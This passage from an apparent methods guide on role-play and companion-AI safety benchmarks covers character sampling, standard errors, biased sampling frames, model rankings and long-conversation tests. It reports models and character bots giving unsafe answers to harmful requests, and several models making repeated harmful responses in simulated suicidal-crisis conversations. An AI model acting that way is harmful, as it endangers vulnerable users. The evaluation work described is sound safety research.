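0.67 × 0.305 + 0.33 × x

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate could be anywhere from 20% to 53%. If original characters account for half of the chats, the range for chats is 15% to 65%. A designer can narrow this range by assuming that original characters behave much like media ones, but the benchmark doesn't support that assumption. Testing even a modest number of original characters would provide evidence on whether they do.

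### Why characters count for more than answers

A rate from a sample also has a margin of error, and a role-play benchmark's margin will look far too small if every answer is counted as independent evidence. *Beware of Your Po!* tested its remedy on ten roles and gave each one all 520 AdvBench requests, which makes 5,200 answers for each method. The 520 answers from Freddy Krueger are mostly evidence about that one character and reveal little about how another villain would answer.

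To generalise beyond the ten roles, researchers have to treat them as a random sample of the characters they might have used. The standard error, which measures how far the average would typically vary from one sample to another, is then

SE = √(σ² / K + r(1 − r) / N)

where K is the number of characters, N is the total number of answers, r is the average rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the characters' true rates. Suppose σ is 0.15, and r is 0.24, close to the share of requests that the ten LLaMA roles failed to refuse:

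√(0.15² / 10 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 5,200) ≈ 0.048

Treating all 5,200 answers as independent leaves out the part with σ, and gives only 0.006. Adding more questions hardly helps, because even a million per character would leave the standard error at 0.047. More characters help a great deal:

| Design | Total answers | Standard error | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 characters, answers wrongly treated as independent | 5,200 | 0.006 | ±1.2 |
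| 10 characters, 520 questions each | 5,200 | 0.048 | ±10.8 |
| 95 characters, 55 questions each | 5,225 | 0.016 | ±3.3 |
| 95 characters, 520 questions each | 49,400 | 0.016 | ±3.1 |

Going from 10 characters to 95 cuts the margin of error by more than two-thirds, with almost no increase in the number of answers. Asking each of the 95 characters all 520 questions requires nearly ten times as many answers and reduces the margin by only another 0.2 points.

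The questions are also a sample, and the table doesn't include the error from choosing them. That error could be large if all 95 characters answered the same 55 questions. Wei and colleagues avoided most of it by dividing the full set of questions among the characters.

The assumed standard deviation of 0.15 is probably too low for these ten roles. The four known refusal rates run from 23.5% to 94.0%, so the standard deviation across all ten must be about 0.20 or more, whatever the other six scored. That would put the standard error at 0.063 or higher. But the researchers deliberately picked both positive and negative roles, and ten roles picked at random might differ less.

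In this case, the average refusal rate for the ten LLaMA roles was 76.4%, close to the 74.8% for all 95, but a reader who saw only the ten couldn't have known it was close.

### Where the argument comes from

Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than 50 years. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates it with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and in the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but an analysis that ignores how much nouns differ from one another supports only the first.

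Herbert Clark named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). An analysis that treats items as a fixed effect covers only the items in the experiment, while one that treats them as a random effect regards them as a sample from a larger group. Judd, Westfall and Kenny found the same problem in experiments that use photographs of Black and white people to measure attitudes to race. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), they recommend mixed models, which estimate how much results vary between participants and between photographs. In a role-play benchmark, a mixed model would estimate how much results vary between characters and between questions.

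In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the criticism to tasks and research sites. He argues that psychologists routinely draw broad conclusions that their statistics don't support, and that this can greatly increase the number of false positives. Simulations in Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, false positives could be at least ten times as common as intended. At the usual 5% threshold, at least half of all experiments with no real effect would then appear to find one.

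The problem is worst when each category has only one example. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that researchers need several examples of a category whenever those examples might differ. The suicidal-crisis test by Liao and colleagues had one therapist, one bully and one best friend from Character.AI. If characters of the same type differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two single characters has a standard error of at least 15 × √2 ≈ 21 points. The therapist scored 7.5 points higher than the best friend, which is about a third of that standard error. More conversations per character would not reduce the standard error below 21 points.

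Critics object, among other things, that researchers rarely pick their items at random. Schuurman (2011), in lecture slides on the debate, summarises the view of Raaijmakers and colleagues that careful matching removes most of the bias, so the simpler analysis is good enough. This is a fair point about comparisons. For instance, Peng and Chen gave models the same characters with and without their names, so differences between characters couldn't explain the result. But matching doesn't help with estimating an overall unsafe-answer rate, because there is nothing to match.

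Another objection is that the correction can miss real effects. Forster and Dickinson found that Clark's proposed test was very conservative when items varied little. This is less of a concern here because characters on live platforms vary more than chance predicts. Mixed models also estimate the variation from the data, although ten characters provide little data for that estimate.

*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a reply to Yarkoni, makes the deeper objection that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept, so nobody can treat the measures in a study as a sample from that set. The objection has some force against claims about "villains in general", because there is no list of all possible villains, but much less against claims about the public characters on one platform on a given day, which researchers can at least partly list.

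Even when the objection is valid, it doesn't justify the smaller margin of error. A researcher who can't say what population the ten characters represent should limit the conclusion to those ten.

### Error bars in AI evaluations

AI researchers took up these ideas much later. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposed treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set. When questions come in related groups, he recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similar answers within a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the usual formula. Questions in a role-play benchmark are grouped by character in the same way that DROP's are grouped by passage.

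Many evaluations still have no error bars at all, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces free software for calculating them.

The formulas become unreliable with small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the standard ones below a few hundred data points, and one of its examples is a tool-use test with only 20 questions. When generalising to other characters, a benchmark with ten characters has ten data points. The margin of ±10.8 points in the table above uses a wider multiplier for small samples (2.26 instead of 1.96), but it still assumes that the characters' rates roughly follow a bell curve. That assumption may not hold for the ten LLaMA roles, whose refusal rates are widely spread.

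Whether to treat the characters as fixed or as a random sample depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. NIST tested 22 models and found that some pairs differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set.

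As a description of RoleBench, the average for all 95 English roles has no sampling error from the choice of characters, because it includes every English role. As an estimate for film and television characters in general, its margin of error would be about three points under the assumptions above, but only if the roles were a fair sample, which they aren't.

Adding more characters to the sample can't reduce the error that comes from the AI judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three AI judges to rate 141 answers from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences connected with the judges accounted for 73% of the uncertainty in the average score, while the wording of the judges' instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error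 by 49% but cost nine times as much. The most elaborate design cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduced the error by only another 5%.

Those shares come from a small set in which 94% of the answers were safe, so they may not apply to a benchmark full of villains. Still, a designer who tests 95 characters with a single judge should expect the true uncertainty to be larger than ±3 points.

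### Why a larger sample does not cure a biased frame

A margin of error accounts for chance in which characters are sampled, but not for bias from excluding some characters entirely. For example, a benchmark based on film scripts excludes characters that users invent.

In the invented example, the reweighted rate was 30.5% and the true rate was 37.4%. Suppose characters within each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. With ten characters, the 95% margin would be about ±12 points, giving an interval from 18% to 43%, which includes the true rate. With 95 characters, the estimate would be slightly better, but the margin would shrink to about ±4 points. The interval, from 27% to 34%, would then be much more misleading because it excludes the true rate.

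The typical total error combines the bias and the standard error:

total error = √(bias² + SE²)

With a bias of 6.9 points, the root-mean-square error falls from about 8.8 points with ten characters to 7.1 with 95. Adding more film characters can't bring it below 6.9, because the bias stays the same.

Messing found a similar pattern in simulations. Intervals that left out the error from the choice of judge and prompt contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed while that error stayed the same size.

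High agreement between repeated tests doesn't rule out this kind of bias. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of language learners, points out that if every judge rewards something irrelevant, such as longer answers, measured reliability goes up. Similarly, five benchmarks that all take their characters from film scripts could agree closely and all give the wrong result for a character platform.

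### When rankings survive

Many benchmark readers want to know which model is safer and don't need exact unsafe-answer rates. An unrepresentative sample distorts that comparison less than it distorts the rates. The table adds two more invented models to the example, and Model A keeps the benchmark rates used above.

| Model | Antagonists | Neutral | Friends | Average with benchmark shares | Average with platform shares |
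|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.305 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.380 | 0.323 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.153 |

Model C is safer than the others in every group, so it comes first with any mix of characters. The order of models A and B depends on the mix, because B is safer as an antagonist and A is safer as a friend. A benchmark with too many antagonists therefore favours B. A designer can check for this by comparing the models within each group before averaging.

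Differences in behaviour can cancel out too when models are ranked. If original characters raise every model's unsafe-answer rate by seven points, the ranking will be right even though every published rate is wrong. The ranking may be wrong if some models depend more than others on already knowing the character, as Wu and colleagues' acting scores suggest they do.

Comparisons also have smaller margins of error when every model plays the same characters, because a character that is hard for one model is often hard for another. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

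√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × c × SE_A × SE_B)

where c is the correlation between the two models' scores. With ten characters and a standard error of 0.048 for each model, the difference has a standard error of 0.068 if the scores are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.030.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether safety rankings of role-playing models stay the same when original characters replace media characters. The closest evidence is about acting quality, and it suggests the rankings might change. In a small test by Zhou and colleagues, all three benchmarks ranked models less reliably for celebrities and everyday figures than for fictional characters.

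Large differences in safety are more likely to hold when the characters change. In the suicidal-crisis test, Replika and the three Character.AI characters averaged between 12.0 and 17.4 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. A different best friend or bully would be unlikely to close that gap. Models with similar scores can easily change rank even when the characters stay the same. Messing cites research in which reordering the answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, moved models by up to eight places.

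## How to draw a better sample and judge a published benchmark

Adding more characters from a biased list doesn't remove the bias, so a designer who wants an accurate rate has to start with a better list. Survey researchers have standard methods for this that also work for characters.

### The steps in order

1. Write down the claim before choosing any characters. "Public English-language characters on Character.AI give unsafe answers to 30% of these requests" is a claim that a sample can support. "AI characters are unsafe" is not, because nobody could list all the characters it covers.
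2. Decide whether every character or every conversation should count equally. A moderator who reviews characters one at a time needs a rate per character, while a regulator who wants to know what users experience needs a rate per conversation.
3. Obtain a frame. A platform's owner has the full list, including private characters, but outsiders have to collect their own or borrow one. Lee and Joseph offer their Character.AI data to other academics on request, although it is now nearly two years old. The frame has to match the claim. In Deng and colleagues' data, Character.AI made up only 33.1% of reported use of role-playing companions, so a list from that site can't support a claim about all of them.
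4. Divide the frame into groups that are likely to differ in safety, such as heavily and lightly used characters, media and original ones, or friends, lovers and enemies. Too many groups leave too few characters in each. Zhou and colleagues sorted their characters into 25 categories, which would leave only eight per category in a sample of 200.
5. Draw characters at random within each group, and fix the list before testing any model. Otherwise it is tempting to replace dull characters with ones that fail in striking ways. A randomly drawn reserve list can cover characters that disappear.
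6. Give every model the same characters, requests and settings.
7. Report the rate for each group, the weights behind the overall rate, the number of characters, a margin of error that treats characters as the sample, and the kinds of character missing from the frame.

Account settings can distort step 3. Most of the platforms that Wei and colleagues tested ask new users which gender of character they want to see, then hide the others. A list collected through a single account could omit about half the site's characters. Many platforms also let users hide adult characters, so a designer should record both settings along with the date.

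A language model can sort characters into groups for step 4, but people should check a sample of its labels. In Wei and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the majority vote of three models for 91.2% of 1,000 characters. Gemini was one of those three models, which slightly inflates the figure, so the researchers' own check of 100 characters is better evidence.

### A worked example

About 1.6% of the characters in Lee and Joseph's data receive 80% of the chats. A simple random sample of 200 characters would include about three of these heavily used ones (200 × 0.016 = 3.2), and those three would have to represent 80% of all chats. About one sample in 25 would include none of them.

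Suppose a designer instead draws 100 heavily used characters and 100 others, and finds unsafe-answer rates of 0.70 and 0.60. These rates are invented. The rate per chat is

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.68

and the rate per character is

0.016 × 0.70 + 0.984 × 0.60 ≈ 0.60

The rate per chat and the rate per character come from the same 200 characters, and both are correct. The plain average of the sample is 0.65, which matches neither rate.

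Drawing equal numbers from the two groups makes the rate per chat much more precise. If characters within each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, its 95% margin of error is about ±2.4 percentage points, compared with roughly ±14 for a simple random draw that happens to include three heavily used characters. The margin for the rate per character widens slightly, from ±2.1 points to ±2.9.

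The example assumes that characters in the same group have similar numbers of chats, but on Character.AI the numbers vary widely. Scaramouche alone has 457 million chats. To get an accurate rate per chat, the designer can make each character's chance of selection proportional to its number of chats, then take an unweighted average within the group. Selecting characters with equal chances and weighting the results by chats afterwards also works, but one or two very popular characters could then determine most of the result.

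### Where to get original characters

A designer who needs original characters can collect public user-made ones, pay people to write new ones, or generate them with a model. The ratings below are this reference's own.

| Source | Realism | Consent | Privacy | Cost | Ease of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, user-made | Highest | Creators rarely agreed to research | Profiles may contain personal details | Moderate | Poor, unless researchers save copies |
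| Commissioned | Depends on the writers | Part of the contract | Low risk | Highest | Good |
| Generated | Lowest, unless modelled on real use | Not needed for invented people | Low risk | Lowest | Good |

Lee and Joseph avoid quoting public characters with fewer than 50,000 interactions, because the creators might reasonably see them as semi-private. A benchmark that followed the same rule could publish only popular characters, since the median character has 373 interactions. One solution is to publish the popular profiles and share the rest only with researchers who agree to keep them private.

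Testing public characters on a live platform also takes time and sometimes money. Wei and colleagues spent about a week on each platform because they asked their questions one at a time to avoid overloading the sites, and they paid for subscriptions where necessary.

A stranger paid to create characters for a benchmark may be reluctant to write the jealous boyfriend or obsessive bully that many people choose in private. It would probably help to hire regular users of character platforms and ask them for characters they would want to talk to themselves.

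### Generated characters and repetition

Generating characters with a model takes little effort, but many of them may be nearly the same. For *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models*, El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues (2025) considered having a model invent the benchmark's characters. They found that it had limited creativity and "kept producing the same profiles", though they don't report how often. A thousand such characters might provide little more information than a few dozen.

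One solution was to have a program set each character's details, including name, age, race, tastes, personality and appearance. GPT-4o then turned the details into a description. The 3,125 resulting characters include a Moon Elf warrior and a detective who plants evidence.

Volunteers then decided how the characters would react in various situations. The researchers kept a yes-or-no question only if more than 70% of the volunteers gave the same answer, and dropped any question with fewer than three responses. Nearly all the characters remained (3,061), but fewer than half of the 18,850 situations did. This filter gives the benchmark a clear answer key, but in a safety test it could remove the ambiguous situations where a model is most likely to make a mistake.

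The program makes characters varied but not representative. Varying their species and eye colour won't ensure that the sample has the right proportion of possessive husbands. A designer could fix this by setting the program's probabilities from real data. For example, Kieserman and colleagues found that 63% of popular Character.AI profiles had an intimate relationship with the user, so the program could give 63% of its characters one.

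Another way to avoid repetition is to start from a large collection of short character descriptions. In *OpenCharacter*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expanded one-line personas into 20,000 character profiles, which they used to train a model to play characters it hadn't seen before. The personas came from Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024), which contains a billion personas compiled automatically from web data. Its variety is useful, but it may not reflect the characters people want as companions, since it probably has many more ordinary professionals, such as accountants, than romance characters, such as mafia husbands.

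PALATE, the test in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, may offer the best compromise for a public benchmark. Most of its 300 profiles borrow themes from popular characters in role-play communities, but the researchers wrote new names, backgrounds and dialogue, and released none of the community's text. The profiles therefore reflect popular tastes without copying anyone's character, but the test provides little information about the many characters that hardly anyone uses.

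Safety researchers who reuse these profiles should replace the accompanying prompt. It includes an instruction to avoid explicit sex, graphic violence and real-world harm, so a low rate of unsafe answers could come from that instruction rather than the model's usual behaviour.

Wherever the characters come from, people should check whether they seem real. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has a rating scale that a designer could adapt. The lowest rating is for scenarios that feel fake or confusing. A "very good" scenario must feel natural and give the model several chances to show the behaviour under test without forcing a particular response.

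### Paired tests that isolate a cause

A representative sample gives an accurate rate but doesn't explain it. If media characters turn out to be less safe than original ones, the reason could be their fame, their longer profiles or the number of villains among them. To find out, researchers can test two versions of the same character that differ in only one respect:

| Possible cause | Two versions of the character | What could go wrong |
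|---|---|---|
| Fame | Real name or invented name | The model recognises the character anyway |
| Length of profile | Full profile or one line | The short version also loses the character's cruelty or kindness |
| Disposition | Kind or cruel | The edited profile contradicts itself |

The hidden-name experiment by Peng and Chen is a good template for testing the effect of fame, but they left the names of the character's friends in place. A stricter version would change those too, then ask the model at the end to name the character it was playing. An answer of "Sukuna" would show that changing the names hadn't hidden the character. Researchers should also try two different invented names, because names suggest gender and nationality. If switching between the invented names changes the answers as much as removing the real one, fame isn't the explanation.

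To test the effect of profile length, researchers need many characters and conversations long enough for problems to appear. *ANIMASK* (2026) compared characters in a simulated story with and without their profiles. The same model averaged 96.4 out of 100 for showing the right traits with profiles and 79.3 without them. Half of the characters without profiles still scored 90 or more, but a fifth finished below 60, compared with about one in a hundred of those with profiles. Scores for the characters without profiles also fell by 13 points over the story. A short test of a few characters could easily have missed both problems.

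A profile's layout seems to matter less. Jun and colleagues compared profiles divided into labelled fields with the same information written as continuous text. On PersonaGym, scores differed by at most 0.07 points out of 5. On CoSER, scores differed significantly for two of the five models, but one did better with fields and the other with continuous text. A designer can therefore pick either layout and use it throughout, at least when the profiles are detailed.

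Disposition is the hardest to isolate, because turning a kind character cruel can leave a muddled profile. Changing a single field, as Jun and colleagues also did, is less likely to damage the profile than rewriting nearly everything. Researchers could also have a model reword the original profile without changing its meaning. If the reworded version does worse too, the rewriting itself is partly causing the decline.

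Combining two of these tests can show whether one cause depends on another. Suppose the unsafe-answer rates for a group of media characters are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Full profile | One-line profile |
|---|---|---|
| Real name | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Invented name | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The famous name adds one percentage point with a full profile and eight with a one-line profile. A benchmark that used only full profiles would suggest that fame hardly matters, which would be wrong for a platform where many creators write very short profiles.

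### Why companion use calls for long conversations

Many people talk to the same companion for weeks, so a test that opens a new chat for each question can miss much of what happens. *CompanionSafe* found that unsafe conversations were almost three times as common when the companion spoke seven times instead of once.

Companion apps also often behave differently once they have some history with a user, so the simulated users in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* got to know each companion before raising anything risky. The researchers then steered the conversations towards particular subjects, because a dangerous one might never have come up by itself. A second model checked each line before a simulated user sent it. If the line didn't fit the person or the situation, the simulator had up to two more tries.

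Simulated users are a weak point of most long tests. PALATE showed a judge model two messages, one from a real user and one from a simulated user, and asked it to pick the human. An ordinary model told to play the user fooled the judge only 18% of the time. Models trained on the past chats of individual volunteers did so 56% of the time, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the difference. Only five volunteers took part, but the result suggests that many benchmarks test companions with simulated users who don't write like real people. Nobody knows whether this makes the companions look safer or less safe.

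Each model should also take part in the conversation from the beginning. Some benchmarks save effort by giving every model the same half-finished conversation to continue. PALATE tested this with well-written and poorly written versions of the same conversations. Four models averaged 4.64 out of 5 after the good version and 4.30 after the poor one. The gap was 0.57 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.10 for GPT-5.1, so the choice of conversation can favour one model over another. These scores measure quality, but safety could be affected in the same way. A model might be less likely to object to a dangerous plan if the conversation it is given shows its character encouraging the plan for ten turns.

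Long tests also need a definition of failure. In the 20-turn crisis conversations that Liao and colleagues ran, GPT-5.5 made at least one harmful response in 48.3% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 46.7%. They made five or more in only 16.7% and 10.0%, respectively. It is better to report both measures, because the first alone would make occasional mistakes look like a steady pattern. Recognising that a user is in crisis shouldn't count as a success by itself. Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85.0% of conversations but still made five or more harmful responses in 82.5%.

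A designer with a fixed budget can test far fewer characters with long conversations, because a 20-turn conversation takes as many replies as 20 separate questions. A sensible compromise is to ask all 200 characters single questions, then hold long conversations with perhaps 40 of them, drawn at random from the same groups.

### Questions to ask about a published benchmark

The same steps can help a reader judge a published benchmark. The table applies them to Wei and colleagues' test of character platforms, which has one of the most realistic samples of any safety benchmark.

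| Question | Answer for Wei and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|
| What does the claim cover? | 16 popular character platforms, but no companion apps |
| Which characters could never be in the sample? | Private ones, and those that are neither very popular nor in the default listing |
| Does each character or each chat count equally? | Neither, because the popular and random sets each supply half the result |
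| How many characters are there? | 200 per platform, 3,200 in total |
| Are there separate results for media and original characters? | No, though the published data would allow them |
| Do the requests resemble normal use? | Only partly, since they are difficult harmful questions in new chats |
| Did people check the judge? | Yes, on 500 answers, but not for each type of character |
| Can others repeat the test? | The questions and answers are public, but the platforms keep changing |

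Weighting the two sets equally has a limited effect on a platform's rate. Popular and random characters differed by about 10 points at most, so giving one set all the weight would move the rate by only about five points. But neither set covers the characters in between. On Character.AI, 80% of the chats in Lee and Joseph's data involve about 48,000 characters, and a list of 100 popular ones may not represent them well.

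MD-Judge agreed with another automated judge, Qwen3Guard, on 92.1% of answers, but with the researchers on only 85%. Agreement with people is the better test because two automated judges can make the same mistakes. The evidence for MD-Judge is therefore good, but a little weaker than the first figure suggests.

Some of the claims that a reader might want to make are well supported by this sample, and others are not:

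| Claim | Does the sample support it? |
|---|---|
| Prominent characters on these platforms often gave unsafe answers to difficult harmful questions | Yes |
| Joyland was less safe than LoveScape on this test | Yes, the gap is about 41 points |
| Villains gave more unsafe answers than friends | Yes, but other traits may explain part of the difference |
| 65.1% of ordinary conversations on these platforms are unsafe | No, ordinary users ask different things |
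| Media characters are less safe than original ones, or the reverse | Not until someone labels the characters and compares them |
| Companion apps are as unsafe as character platforms | No, the sample contains no companion apps |
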